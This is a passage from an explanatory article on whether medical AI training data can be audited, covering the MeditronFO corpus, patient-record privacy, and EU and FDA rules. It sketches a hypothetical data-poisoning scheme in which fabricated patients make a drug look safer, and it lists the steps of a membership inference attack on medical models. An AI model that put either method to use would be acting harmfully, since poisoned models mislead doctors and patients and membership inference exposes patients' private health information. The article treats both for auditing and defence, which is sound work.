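There is no evidence that anyone planted the stroke or diabetes data to cause harm. The uploaders may have generated practice data, or heavily edited real records, without explaining that they had. But a deliberate poisoner could have uploaded data in the same way, and it might have looked no different.

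Suppose a company wants its blood pressure drug to look better than it is. For almost no money, someone working for it carries out false-fact poisoning by uploading a table of 100,000 invented patients, in which those who take the drug have half as many strokes as similar patients who don't. Researchers download the table, train a model on 80% of the rows and test it on the rest. The model does well on the test because those rows contain the same false pattern. Doctors then use the model, and it predicts low risk for patients on the drug.

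Testing the model on patients from a hospital that had no part in making the table would probably expose the fraud, because the drug would not lower their risk as the model predicts. More studies of the same table would not expose it, since they would all find the same pattern, and a cryptographic hash would show only that everyone had downloaded the same false file. This is one reason to distrust a prediction model tested only on rows from its own dataset.

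Checking for the warning signs that Gibson and colleagues found would not reliably catch such an attacker either. A careful attacker would make every row different and delete some values to imitate the gaps in real records. An inspector would then have to ask the source hospital whether the patients were real, which is impossible if the dataset doesn't name the hospital.

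## MeditronFO: a medical training corpus published for audit

The stroke and diabetes datasets were public, but nobody had published how they were made. MeditronFO, a project at the Swiss university EPFL, publishes its data and explains how it was made. It consists of several medical language models, the corpus used to fine-tune them, and the prompts, code and settings that produced both. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues first described it in May 2026, in *Fully Open Meditron*, and issued a revision in December that changed several of the main figures.

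The researchers argue that an auditor cannot tell from a model's parameters whether it learned from clinical guidelines, leaked test questions or text another model made up. The auditor therefore needs both the data and the pipeline, the series of steps that turned the sources into training examples. "We would never trust a clinician whose training can't be verified," Theimer-Lienhard says in EPFL's announcement. The comparison is only partly apt, because hospitals verify a doctor's qualifications but not everything she has read, and they also rely on exams and supervised practice.

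### Which parts are open

Fine-tuning starts from an existing base model, so publishing only the medical examples would leave most of the model's training data unpublished. The researchers therefore used three families of fully open general-purpose models: Apertus, from EPFL and ETH Zurich; OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle; and EuroLLM, from a European consortium. Open pretraining data has already helped outside researchers. For example, Graf and colleagues' study of planted comments relied on the published filters of Dolma 3, a corpus from the OLMo project.

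Several earlier medical models came with their fine-tuning data but were built on base models whose pretraining data is secret. The table shows how Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues classify some of them.

| Model | Fully open base | Medical data | Data pipeline | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Gemini | No | No | No | No |
| MedGemma-27B | No | No | No | No |
| BioMistral | No | Yes | No | No |
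| HuatuoGPT-o1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemma-3-27B-MeditronFO | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apertus-70B-MeditronFO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Gemma version allows a comparison with MedGemma, which Google built from the same base model. The classification has no column for the model that wrote the answers in the MeditronFO corpus. That model was gpt-oss-120b, released by OpenAI with open weights but without its training data.

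### From exam questions to training examples

The pipeline works as follows:

1. The researchers take the training portions of eight public sets of medical questions. In the May version these held 216,719 questions, 84% of them from Indian medical entrance exams.
2. They add 14,192 clinical guidelines. Just over half of these, 7,216, come from Drugs.com, a commercial website with information about medicines.
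3. They have gpt-oss-120b write new exam questions modelled on the public ones, and ten multiple-choice questions from each guideline. It also writes new patient cases, modelled on cases by clinicians from MOOVE, EPFL's platform for evaluating medical models.
4. The same model answers the questions and explains its reasoning. If a question has a known correct answer, the model gets up to eight attempts to match it, and a program discards the answers that don't.
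5. Another program removes examples whose wording overlaps with the questions later used to test the models.

The final corpus has 533,888 examples.

Four doctors helped write the prompts for the synthetic material. They had worked in Europe, the United States and several African countries, in fields including emergency medicine, paediatrics and surgery. In an early prompt, the team told the model to avoid outdated content. This risked excluding treatments that are still standard where resources are scarce, so the team refined the prompt. At the doctors' request, the team also asked for clear locations and disease timelines, and excluded weak sources such as WikiDoc. Questions could include misleading details, as real cases might, but answers had to be based on evidence.

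The researchers wanted synthetic questions because the public ones have gaps. In the May version, emergency care rose from 15.0% of the source material to 38.7% of the new patient cases, and life-threatening conditions from 8.6% to 31.8%. The researchers had also found too few questions about children and older people, but the new exam questions made this gap worse, with the share about adults rising from 35.8% in the public questions to 84.6%.

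Publishing the pipeline also makes the researchers' figures easier to check. The May paper reported 46,469 guidelines and 145,681 questions based on them. At ten questions per guideline, that many questions would come from only about 14,600 guidelines, which is much closer to the December figure of 14,192. EPFL's announcement says "more than 46,000", and the model's Hugging Face page, EPFLiGHT's *Apertus 70B MeditronFO*, also gave the old number.

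### What the audit found

The lab's Hugging Face account, EPFLiGHT, has described the corpus as "~601k clinician-audited examples". This is misleading because, for the May version, the four doctors read three sample questions and answers for each prompt template. The researchers acknowledge that such a review can find faults that a prompt causes repeatedly, but not errors in individual items.

One clinician later read 60 items from an earlier version of the corpus and rejected 10 of them, or 16.7%. So small a sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. A standard formula for the 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is:

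(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share rejected (0.167), n is the number of items (60), and z is 1.96. The 95% confidence interval is 9.3% to 28.0%. If the final corpus had the same error rate, this clinician would reject about 50,000 to 150,000 of its examples. A sample of 600 would have narrowed the uncertainty to about three percentage points either way.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. Another clinician might have rejected different items, and clinicians often disagree about medical answers. When two clinicians compared the same pair of answers on MOOVE, their agreement was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

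For the final corpus, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used two language models as judges, which flagged 9.7% and 12.2% of the sampled items. The drop from 16.7% may not reflect an improvement, because the judges miss many errors. On the 60 items that the clinician had read, the judges found only 3 of 6 factual errors and 1 of 4 hallucinations. These numbers are too small to estimate a detection rate reliably, and for factual errors the rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

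The real error rate, e, depends on how many bad items the judges catch and how many good ones they flag by mistake:

e = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

Here d is the share of bad items that the judges catch, and f is the share of good items that they flag. If the judges catch half of the bad items and never flag a good one, the flagged shares imply that 19% to 24% of the corpus is bad. If they still catch half but also flag 5% of good items, the estimate falls to between 10% and 16%. The judges' results therefore don't show that the final corpus is better than the one the clinician read.

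Still, anyone with medical training can download the corpus, draw a new sample and publish a better estimate, which nobody outside Google can do for MedGemma's data.

### Faults inherited from the teacher

A model that writes training examples is called a teacher, and the model that learns from them is its student. Suppose the teacher, gpt-oss-120b, had learned from a poisoned or outdated web page that a drug is safe to take with warfarin, when it is not. It could repeat this error in its explanations, and the student would learn it even though every line of the corpus is public.

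The check against known answers offers limited protection because it looks only at which option the teacher chose. A teacher that guesses at random among five options has a good chance of choosing the right one at least once in eight attempts:

1 − (4/5)⁸ ≈ 0.83

So about 83% of the questions the teacher model could only guess at would still pass, with an invented explanation attached to the right answer. This should affect a minority of questions, since gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The check is weaker for guideline questions, because the teacher also wrote the answer key, and it can't assess open-ended patient cases, which have no answer key.

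An auditor can partly trace such a fault. If the student gives dangerous advice about warfarin, she can search the 533,888 examples for it. If she finds it, she can delete it and repeat the fine-tuning, which in May took less than seven hours on 32 processors for the largest model. If not, she can search Apertus's pretraining data. But she cannot find out why gpt-oss-120b wrote the advice, or what else it learned from the same page.

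The researchers chose gpt-oss-120b as the teacher because it was the strongest openly available model they tested on medical questions. A fully open teacher would have closed this gap in the audit but given worse answers. Apertus-70B, which they fine-tuned, scored only 60.6% on MedQA in May. The researchers suggest using fully open teachers in future.

The researchers also tested a second teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, on the same questions. The Apertus-70B model that learned from Qwen's answers scored 6.4 percentage points lower on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, but 6.8 points higher on a test of following instructions. Comparing two teachers could help an audit, because clinicians could start with the questions on which the teachers disagree. This would miss any falsehood that both had picked up from the web.

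### The cost in performance

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested the models on four sets of multiple-choice questions and on HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which another model grades longer answers against criteria written by doctors. The table below shows the December results for the largest model.

| Test | Apertus-70B | Apertus-70B-MeditronFO |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 60.2% |
| MedQA | 61.9% | 71.1% |
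| PubMedQA | 74.7% | 74.9% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.0% | 17.3% |
| HealthBench | 39.4% | 49.3% |
| Average | 48.35% | 54.56% |

MedGemma-27B averaged 63.75% with fewer than half as many parameters. Fine-tuning on open data therefore closed about 40% of the gap between Apertus and MedGemma:

(54.56 − 48.35) / (63.75 − 48.35) = 6.21 / 15.40 ≈ 0.40

Much of this gap comes from the base models rather than the medical data. In the May tests, the general-purpose model Gemma 3, from which Google built MedGemma, scored 10.4 points higher than Apertus-70B before any medical fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the MeditronFO corpus, Gemma averaged 58.6% and Apertus 53.8%, compared with 60.7% for MedGemma. The base model therefore accounted for about 70% of the remaining gap between Apertus and MedGemma, and Google's medical training for only about two points. Gemma's pretraining data is secret, so a developer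 who wants the whole model to be open has to accept the weaker base model.

The scores also depend on how the researchers run the tests. In May, fine-tuning appeared to raise the PubMedQA score of the smallest Apertus model, with 8 billion parameters, from 37.6% to 75.6%. In December, the same base model scored 74.3%, and fine-tuning lowered this to 71.4%. The May test may have misread many of the base model's answers. The model's average gain on the five tests fell from 12.8 points in May to about 5.9 in December.

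Most of the improvement did not require synthetic questions. When the researchers trained Apertus-70B on only the public questions, with gpt-oss-120b's answers, it averaged about 53.1% on the five tests, achieving three quarters of the gain in less than a quarter of the training steps. Leaving out only the guideline questions made no clear difference to the multiple-choice scores. The full corpus did somewhat better when model judges compared open-ended answers, but a developer who cares most about being able to inspect the data could use a much smaller corpus with a modest loss in performance.

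### Longer answers and clinicians' preferences

HealthBench scores need careful interpretation because longer answers have more room to cover the points on the doctors' lists. The fine-tuned models usually write more than their base models. On the questions used for another test, described below, the typical answer was 20% longer for Apertus-70B and about 2.4 times as long for the 8-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's HealthBench score rose from 26.0% to 42.1%, and some of that gain may come from the longer answers.

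In the other test, language models judge which of two answers a clinician would prefer. The researchers compared these judges' choices with those clinicians had made on MOOVE. Each tested model answered 516 questions, and three judges voted on each pair of answers. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

| MeditronFO version | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | Its base model | 89.7% |
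| Gemma-3-27B | Its base model | 71.0% |
| EuroLLM-9B | Its base model | 50.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | MedGemma-27B | 57.1% |
| Apertus-70B | MedGemma-27B | 35.8% |

Answer length explains little of the result for Apertus-70B. With one of the judges, its win rate against the base model was 89.1% on all questions and 85.8% where the two answers had similar lengths. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the same restriction lowered the rate from 75.3% to 59.5%. The lower figure comes from only 42 pairs of answers, so the smaller model may have had no real advantage.

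The judges' choices are reasonable evidence of what clinicians would prefer, but only for the kinds of answers on which the judges were checked. On 1,325 pairs of answers, one judge agreed with the clinicians' most common view 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.0% for an individual clinician. Only three of those pairs included an answer from a MeditronFO model. In May, with a different judge, Apertus-70B-MeditronFO had beaten MedGemma with a win rate of 62.4%, so changes to the test reversed the result.

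The May judge was also poor at recognising harmful answers. On a five-point scale for harmlessness, clinicians rated the answers they preferred 0.76 points higher than those they rejected. The judge's ratings of the two groups differed by only 0.03 points. The researchers concluded that the judge's safety ratings could not show whether a model was ready for use.

### A loss in following instructions

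Fine-tuning made some models much worse at following instructions. IFEval tests this with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a format. Apertus-70B's score fell from 63.4% to 42.9%, and the 8-billion-parameter version's fell from 70.1% to 38.6%. This matters in a hospital, where staff might ask for a summary under fixed headings or in fewer than 100 words.

Specialising in medicine doesn't always lower a model's scores this much. In the May tests, OLMo 2's scores barely fell, and MedGemma scored only about four points less than its base model.

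In May, the researchers tried a remedy, adding a tenth of Tülu 3, an open collection of general instructions and replies. Apertus-70B's instruction-following score recovered from 41.0% to 61.9%, close to the original 64.7%. They wrote that this largely preserved the medical gains, which is true of the multiple-choice tests. But the HealthBench score fell from 40.1% to 32.6%, almost back to the base model's 32.3%, and the win rate against the base model fell from 79.6% to 57.7%.

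The MeditronFO team left Tülu out of the standard corpus, partly to keep it focused and easy to interpret. This is a reasonable choice for research, and the lab states that the models are for research only and not validated for clinical use. EPFL says the team is preparing trials at sites from Switzerland to Tanzania to study whether doctors follow AI advice and how this affects patients.

### The case for closed data

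Developers have three main reasons to keep medical training data closed: performance, licences and privacy. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues agree with much of this reasoning. They write that fully open models generally perform worse than closed ones because their developers cannot use proprietary clinical collections, restricted datasets or secret methods of generating examples.

The performance argument is strongest for whole systems, since a hospital that looked only at the five-test average would choose MedGemma over any MeditronFO model. So far, openness and performance do compete when the base model also has to be open, although Hartley, who directs the EPFL lab, says they "do not have to be competing priorities". If the hospital accepts a closed base model, the Gemma version lets it inspect the medical data and scores about two points below MedGemma on the May average. On HealthBench,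 the Gemma version scored slightly higher than MedGemma, by 58.0% to 55.9%.

Licences can rule out publication even when they allow training. A publisher might let a company train a model on its textbooks but not post them online, where anyone could download them for free. The developer of an open corpus has to leave such books out or replace them with material it may share, such as questions written by a model. Editors have checked the textbooks, but almost nobody has checked the generated questions, so insisting on publication can make the data less reliable.

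Publishing patients' records is harder to justify than publishing textbooks whose publishers could change their terms, because a privacy breach can't be undone. MeditronFO mostly avoids this problem by using exams, guidelines and invented cases. As a result, its models learn medicine as exams and guidelines present it, without the gaps and contradictions of real patient notes.

These reasons justify withholding some of the data, but not all information about it. Developers can still name a textbook they cannot publish. If they cannot publish hospital notes, they can report how many there were, where they came from and how staff removed the names.

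### Datasheets for data that cannot be published

In January 2026, Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) proposed a standard way to release such information in *Transparency-First Medical Language Models*. Their scheme, TeMLM, has three parts:

- A datasheet describes the dataset, including its sources and dates, the rules for including patients, the method for removing identities, the origin of the labels, missing values, and how the team divided the data for training and testing.
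- A model card describes the model, including its intended users, its results for different groups of patients, its known errors, and the conditions under which the developer will update or withdraw it.
- A provenance record lists every step from extracting the notes to releasing the model. For each step it gives details such as the software version, the settings and a cryptographic hash of the result.

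A program can read all three and refuse a release if a required field is empty. The record contains only descriptions, totals and hashes, so the developer can publish it even if the notes have to stay in the hospital.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on discharge notes. An outsider could learn from the record that the hospital split the data by note instead of by patient. Notes about the same person may then appear in both training and testing, which would inflate the results. An auditor with controlled access could also check the stored file against the hash listed for training. But the record would not show that a note contains a false dose.

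MeditronFO could also benefit from such a record. If each step had logged how many guidelines went in and how many questions came out, the researchers might have noticed before publication that the guideline count was wrong.

Imanov and colleagues demonstrated TeMLM on 498,000 synthetic notes and a small model with about 100 million parameters. Using synthetic notes allowed them to publish the whole example, but they didn't have to reconstruct the history of real records, which is the hardest part of the work. A hospital has to find out why a field is blank or who changed a diagnosis code years ago, while a program that generates notes can log its output perfectly. The researchers consider synthetic data useful for testing the tools and process, and recommend testing models on real clinical data before use.

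### A dataset that experts reviewed

MeditronFO's doctors read a small sample of its data. *Building a Human-Verified Clinical Reasoning Dataset via a Human-LLM Hybrid Pipeline* (Ding, Bian et al., 2025) describes a dataset in which people reviewed every item. The team, led by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, started with 3,621 Chinese medical exam questions. It had the model DeepSeek-R1 write explanations and then use them to create new questions, for a total of about 36,200.

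Practising doctors and advanced trainees checked whether each answer was relevant, correct and complete, and approved 34,062 of them. DeepSeek-R1 then tried to answer the questions again without seeing the edited explanations. If it failed five times, the question went to a panel of experienced clinicians, because the wording might be ambiguous or the official answer wrong.

Experts inspected 32,071 of the explanations. They left 81% unchanged, modified 16% and discarded 3%. The first review had already removed about 2,000 questions. These changes and removals support the concern that unreviewed machine-written answers contain many faults, although the experts may have changed some explanations for style or completeness rather than accuracy.

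A reviewer who reads one fluent explanation after another may approve a false one, and the 81% figure does not measure how often this happened. The team could have measured it by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers caught. The repeated-answer test relies on DeepSeek-R1, the same model that wrote the explanations. If the model has learned a falsehood, it will probably give the same wrong answer each time, and the question will pass if the answer key contains the same mistake.

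The paper itself also needed more checking. It gives the dataset's size as 31,247 in one place and 30,000 in another, and has an unfilled "X%" where the share of internal medicine questions should be. It says that models trained on the reviewed data did better than models trained on unreviewed data, but the section for those results is empty, so the paper provides no evidence that the experts' work improved a model.

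If two clinicians each spent five minutes on every example in MeditronFO, reviewing all 533,888 would take about 89,000 hours, or roughly 50 years of full-time work for one person. Training on only the public questions would reduce this to about 36,000 hours, or about 20 years. The Chinese dataset would take about 6,000 hours to review at the same pace.

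## Patient records: privacy, controlled access and what regulators require

MeditronFO's developers could publish their whole corpus because it contains no patient data. But a model that has to summarise hospital notes or predict the course of a chronic disease needs real records that follow people through years of visits, tests and treatments, and researchers have few of these. *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI with Longitudinal EHR Datasets* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cites a finding that only 5% of studies evaluating language models for healthcare used electronic health records. The great majority of published results come from a single collection of records, MIMIC, or from private data.

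### Why removing names is not enough

Before sharing records, hospitals usually remove names, addresses and patient numbers, but the remaining details can still identify someone. Suppose a hospital shares one year's records of 100,000 patients, including each patient's sex, year of birth and week of admission. With 80 birth years, there are 80 × 2 × 52 = 8,320 combinations, so on average about 12 patients share each one. A neighbour might know these three details about a patient and also that the patient has a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. The expected number of other patients who match all four details is about 0.012, so the neighbour would almost certainly find the right record and could read everything else in it.

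Long histories are even more distinctive. Stanford's MedAlign dataset holds 46,252 clinical notes on 275 people, an average of 168 each. Large models for medical imaging could also help someone re-identify patients from their images, according to a study in *npj Digital Medicine* covered in The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* (2026).

A model can also leak information about the de-identified records it learned from. In *De-identification is not enough*, researchers trained a model to assign diagnosis codes to hospital notes without names, then tried to tell which notes it had trained on. With 8,066 training notes, the attack had an "advantage" of 0.47. On the usual definition, this means that the rate at which it flagged notes was 47 percentage points higher for training notes than for other notes. Cutting the notes from 4,000 tokens to 1,500 lowered the advantage to 0.39,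 but it also lowered the model's F1 score at assigning codes from 0.71 to 0.65.

Language models sometimes reproduce their training text word for word. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* reports that models memorise rare sequences at much higher rates than common ones. In hospital notes, a rare sequence may well describe a patient with an unusual illness.

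### Inferring who was in the training data

The Munich study in *Nature*, by Moritz Knolle and colleagues, tested membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular person's record helped to train a model. According to TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), the university's own account, the attacker needs access to the model, a copy of the person's record and enough computing power to train similar models. The attack works as follows:

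1. The attacker obtains a record, such as a blood test stolen from a hospital.
2. The attacker enters it into the target model and notes how confident the prediction is.
3. The attacker enters the same record into a similar model that has never seen it.
4. If the target model is much more confident, the record was probably in its training data, because models tend to be surer about examples they have already seen.

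Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* reports that the study's seven datasets included 21,799 heart traces and 377,110 chest X-rays. The attacks failed for a large proportion of the data, but linked some patients to a model with nearly 100% certainty. The Chinese newspaper mentioned earlier therefore overstated the result when it reported that the attacks almost always succeeded against their targets.

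Earlier studies missed these patients because they measured only the average risk. Suppose an attack identifies 100 patients with certainty and does no better than a coin toss for the other 99,900. Its average accuracy is 50.05%, which looks harmless.

The attacker already has the person's record and learns only that the person was in the group whose data trained the model. In an article for Imperial College London, which took part in the study, Ntumba quotes Ben Glocker as explaining that this reveals little if the group is a broad population. But if a model uses routine blood tests to predict how well a cancer treatment will work, the patients in its training data probably had cancer. Knolle gives the hypothetical example of a former patient whose insurer learns this years later and raises the premium without saying why.

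Patients from under-represented minorities made up a disproportionate share of the 1% at greatest risk, probably because a model has few similar examples to learn from, so each of their records affects it more. Knolle told Physics World that larger models leak more because they produce more of the small differences in confidence that these attacks detect.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) questions how serious the threat is, arguing that an inference threatens privacy only if it is unequivocal, which it rarely is. It also cites evidence that the attacks barely beat guessing on large models trained on big datasets. This conflicts less with Knolle's results than it seems, since the review accepts that some records may remain vulnerable. An attack with average accuracy near 50% can still reveal, with near-certainty, whether a few people's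 records were in the training data.

The point about certainty is stronger. An attacker has to consider how many of the flagged people were really in the training data:

P(member | flagged) = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

π is the share of the attacker's records that were in the training data, TPR is the share of those that the attack flags, and FPR is the share of the other records that it flags by mistake. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 blood tests, 100 of them from training patients (π = 1%), and the attack flags 10 of those 100 (TPR = 10%). With an FPR of 1%, it also flags 99 records by mistake. With an FPR of 0.01%, it flags only about one by mistake. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) therefore judges attacks by how many training records they find at a low FPR.

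*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) adds that the attacker must already know something about the person, and that detecting someone's records in the training data is not by itself a privacy risk, especially if the records were de-identified. The attacks would be much more worrying if they worked with less information. So the danger seems real but concentrated among patients who are unusual, whose records were used to train a model for one disease, or whose records have already leaked.

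### Training with noise

Knolle and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single person's record can change the model much. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, M the training procedure, and S any set of possible results. The procedure must satisfy:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. If S is the set of models that would lead an attacker to conclude "this person was in the data", then:

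TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

If we ignore δ, the share of training-set members that an attack can identify is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate. With a false-positive rate of 1%, that limit is 2.7% if ε is 1. If ε is 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the formula sets no limit. A hospital told that a model is "differentially private" should ask for the value of ε.

Researchers disagree about whether the noise reduces usefulness. Georg Kaissis, a senior researcher on the Munich study, says it does not affect the model's calculations, while the critical review describes a loss of usefulness as the method's main drawback. Physics World reports that few hospitals and clinics have adopted the method.

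The same limit applies to a single poisoned record, but it weakens quickly as an attacker adds more. For k records, ε is multiplied by k, so a procedure with an ε of 1 gives no useful guarantee against 250 poisoned records.

Privacy also complicates the documentation that auditors want. If a datasheet states that every training patient had cancer, an attacker who works out that someone's record was in the training data also learns that the person had cancer. This is a weak reason to withhold the datasheet, because the model's purpose usually reveals the same information, but it does justify testing the model for leaks before release.

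### Free download or approved access

Stanford HAI's *The Open-Source Movement Comes to Medical Datasets* (2021) describes a collection of more than a million annotated medical images that researchers can download for free. Matthew Lungren, who then co-directed the centre that runs it, said that "medical data is a public good". Annotated datasets can cost millions of dollars, so without free ones, only large companies could do much of the research. The centre also expected outsiders to study illnesses that companies overlook and to spot hidden biases, for example in models trained on patients from one location.

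Stanford uses controlled access for patients' histories. Its three collections cover 25,991 people and about 295 million clinical events, or more than 11,000 per person. Stanford HAI considers it infeasible to post such data on a site like Hugging Face. A researcher must apply, sign a data use agreement and rules of behaviour, and show a certificate of training. The data is then free for non-commercial use. Stanford modelled this process on PhysioNet, the platform that hosts MIMIC.

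The two approaches allow different checks.

| Check | Free download | Approved access |
|---|---|---|
| Look for duplicates, missing values and implausible readings | Anyone can | Approved researchers can |
| Repeat someone else's audit | Anyone can | Another approved researcher can |
| Publish suspicious records as evidence | Usually possible | Usually only totals and descriptions |
| Compare a record with the real patient | Only the hospital can | Only the hospital can |
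| Confirm that a company's model used the data | Only with the developer's records | Only with the developer's records |

If someone finds a fault in a controlled-access dataset, the custodian knows who received the data and can warn them, whereas Kaggle's stroke and diabetes files reached an unknown number of people. But an application process discourages people from looking at the data out of curiosity, and someone who only suspects a fault may not spend weeks getting approval to check.

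### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) creates a system of controlled access, the European Health Data Space, for all member states. Hospitals and other holders of health data will have to make records available for approved purposes, which include training and testing AI. The process has six steps:

1. The hospital describes its dataset, and a national health data access body puts the description in a public catalogue. The hospital must check the description at least once a year.
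2. A researcher or company applies, stating the purpose, the data needed and who will use it. The access body publishes the application.
3. The access body decides within three months, or six if the case is complex. If it approves, it issues a data permit for up to ten years, renewable once. Applicants get anonymised data unless they can show that they need records in which codes replace names.
4. The hospital has three months to deliver the data, or six in justified cases. The access body then normally has two months to make it available.
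5. The user works in a secure processing environment, a computer system that only people named in the permit can enter and that keeps a log of what they do. They may take out only non-personal data, such as anonymous statistics.
6. The user publishes the results within 18 months of finishing.

An applicant could therefore wait eight months for the data, or 14 months if both the access body and the hospital need extra time. The law bans permit holders from using the data for marketing, to set someone's insurance premium or to try to identify patients. Fines for these offences can reach €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

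These rules also offer some protection against poisoning. Only a limited number of identifiable people may add, change or delete records in the secure environment, and the access body must have the environment audited regularly, including by third parties. But the audits examine the system's security, so a false reading that an insider entered at the hospital would still reach the environment unchanged.

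Patients may be better placed than auditors to notice such errors. The same law gives people online access to their own records and lets them request corrections free of charge. A patient would know that she never had an operation listed in her file, but no statistical check could establish that. Patient review would not help against Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical recruits, who would not want the false histories in their own files corrected.

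### What an outside auditor would face

The secure environment could make it possible to confirm what a model was trained on, a problem that public datasets leave unsolved. If a developer trains a model there, the logs can show which records the developer used. However, the law only requires access logs to be kept for one year, and the developer could train the model further elsewhere.

Recreating the training data later may be impossible. The access body must delete the data within six months of a permit's expiry, though it may keep the formula for assembling the dataset if the user asks. Patients can opt out at any time, and permits issued afterwards exclude their records. An auditor with a new permit might therefore receive a dataset slightly different from the one used to train the model.

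A foreign auditor such as Gibson, who works at an Australian university, could apply only if Australia joined the European system or the European Commission decided that Australia gave Europeans equally good access to its own data.

Membership inference may also affect whether a developer can take a trained model out of the environment, because the access body must check that downloads contain no personal data. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* links these attacks to the European legal test of whether someone is "reasonably likely" to single out an individual. If Knolle's method can single out an individual using a particular model, the access body has good grounds to refuse the download or require more protection.

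### A label for data quality

Datasets collected with public funding must carry a data quality and utility label, and other data holders may use one. It covers:

- the source of the data and its documentation
- its completeness, uniqueness, accuracy, validity, timeliness and consistency
- how the holder reviews it and examines it for bias
- the period and population it covers
- the time between collecting the data and adding it to the dataset
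- any merging with other datasets

Gibson and colleagues asked about much the same matters. "Uniqueness", for example, should reveal duplicated patients. But the data holder fills in the label, and the access body has to reassess the dataset only if it has reason to believe the label is inaccurate. A hospital that does not know about a poisoned record could honestly give its data a good rating.

The label would not have covered the Kaggle files if private individuals uploaded them, because the law exempts individuals from the duties of data holders unless a member state decides otherwise.

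The law came into force in 2025, but its main provisions on research start in 2029.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | General provisions; member states name their access bodies, and the Commission sets the technical rules for permits, secure environments, catalogues and labels |
| 26 March 2029 | Data permits, secure environments, catalogues and labels for most health data; patients' access to their summaries and prescriptions |
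| 26 March 2031 | Research use of genetic, molecular, clinical trial and research cohort data, and data on social and environmental influences; patients' access to scans, test results and discharge reports |
| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can connect to the system |

Nobody can yet apply for a permit under this law, so its protections and waiting times exist only on paper.

### The EU's AI Act

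The Health Data Space governs access to records, while the AI Act sets requirements for the systems developers build from them. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if, for example, it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale.

Article 10 requires the developer of a high-risk system to manage its training data properly, which includes recording where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned it, and what gaps or biases it has. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 names data poisoning and requires developers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or the pretrained components they build on. The requirement on pretrained components matters for a company that adapts a downloaded model.

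The Act does not specify how to test for poisoning. A developer might restrict who can edit the data, scan it for unusual items and test the model with suspected triggers. An assessor would have to decide whether these measures were enough.

Neither article applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the start because technical standards and national assessment systems were late. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, confirms the new date for AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028. The date is 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, including systems that sort emergency patients by urgency.

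Devices already on the market by then will be exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that starts selling a model in July 2028 could keep selling it for years without meeting Article 10. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit the Act's requirements where medical device law already gives equivalent protection, so the Commission could narrow some of the data duties before they take effect.

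The developer keeps the technical documentation, which describes the training data. The organisation that assesses the device before sale, called a notified body, can get access to the data itself if its task requires it. National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, have similar powers. Hospitals get instructions that should include relevant information about the data, but the public has no right to inspect the data.

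Most general-purpose chatbots are outside these device rules because their developers do not market them for diagnosis or treatment, even though patients use them that way. Since August 2025, a separate part of the Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary can show that a developer used a large web crawl, but not whether the crawl contained a false dose.

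### US guidance on AI-enabled devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Its guidance recommends approaches, but companies may use others.

In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the FDA asks companies to explain how they collected, cleaned, labelled and stored their training and test data. It also asks them to show that the data represents the intended patients and that the test data is independent of the training data. Developers who used the Kaggle stroke data could not have met the first request.

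The FDA's draft lists data poisoning among the security threats that companies should consider. Like the AI Act, it leaves the choice of defence largely to the company, and FDA reviewers see mainly the company's descriptions and test results.

Companies can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a model. Under guidance from December 2024, the plan should explain how the company will manage new data, retrain the model and test it. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This makes it faster to fix a model, but it also means a model retrained on new data can reach patients without the FDA reviewing that data first.

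The draft encourages companies to publish a summary of the model and its data, for example as a model card. The following table compares who sees what under each set of rules.

| Rules | Public | Regulator or approved body | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Health Data Space | Catalogue, permits and published results | The records | The records covered by its permit |
| AI Act, medical devices | Little about the training data | Documentation, and the data where necessary | The data it holds |
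| AI Act, general-purpose models | A summary of the training content | Further documentation on request | The data it holds |
| FDA guidance | A summary, with details that vary | Descriptions of the data and test results | The data it holds |

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model does not hold the model's pretraining corpus, so a regulator that can request only the data the company holds cannot get the corpus from it.

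### Whether approved auditors can replace the public

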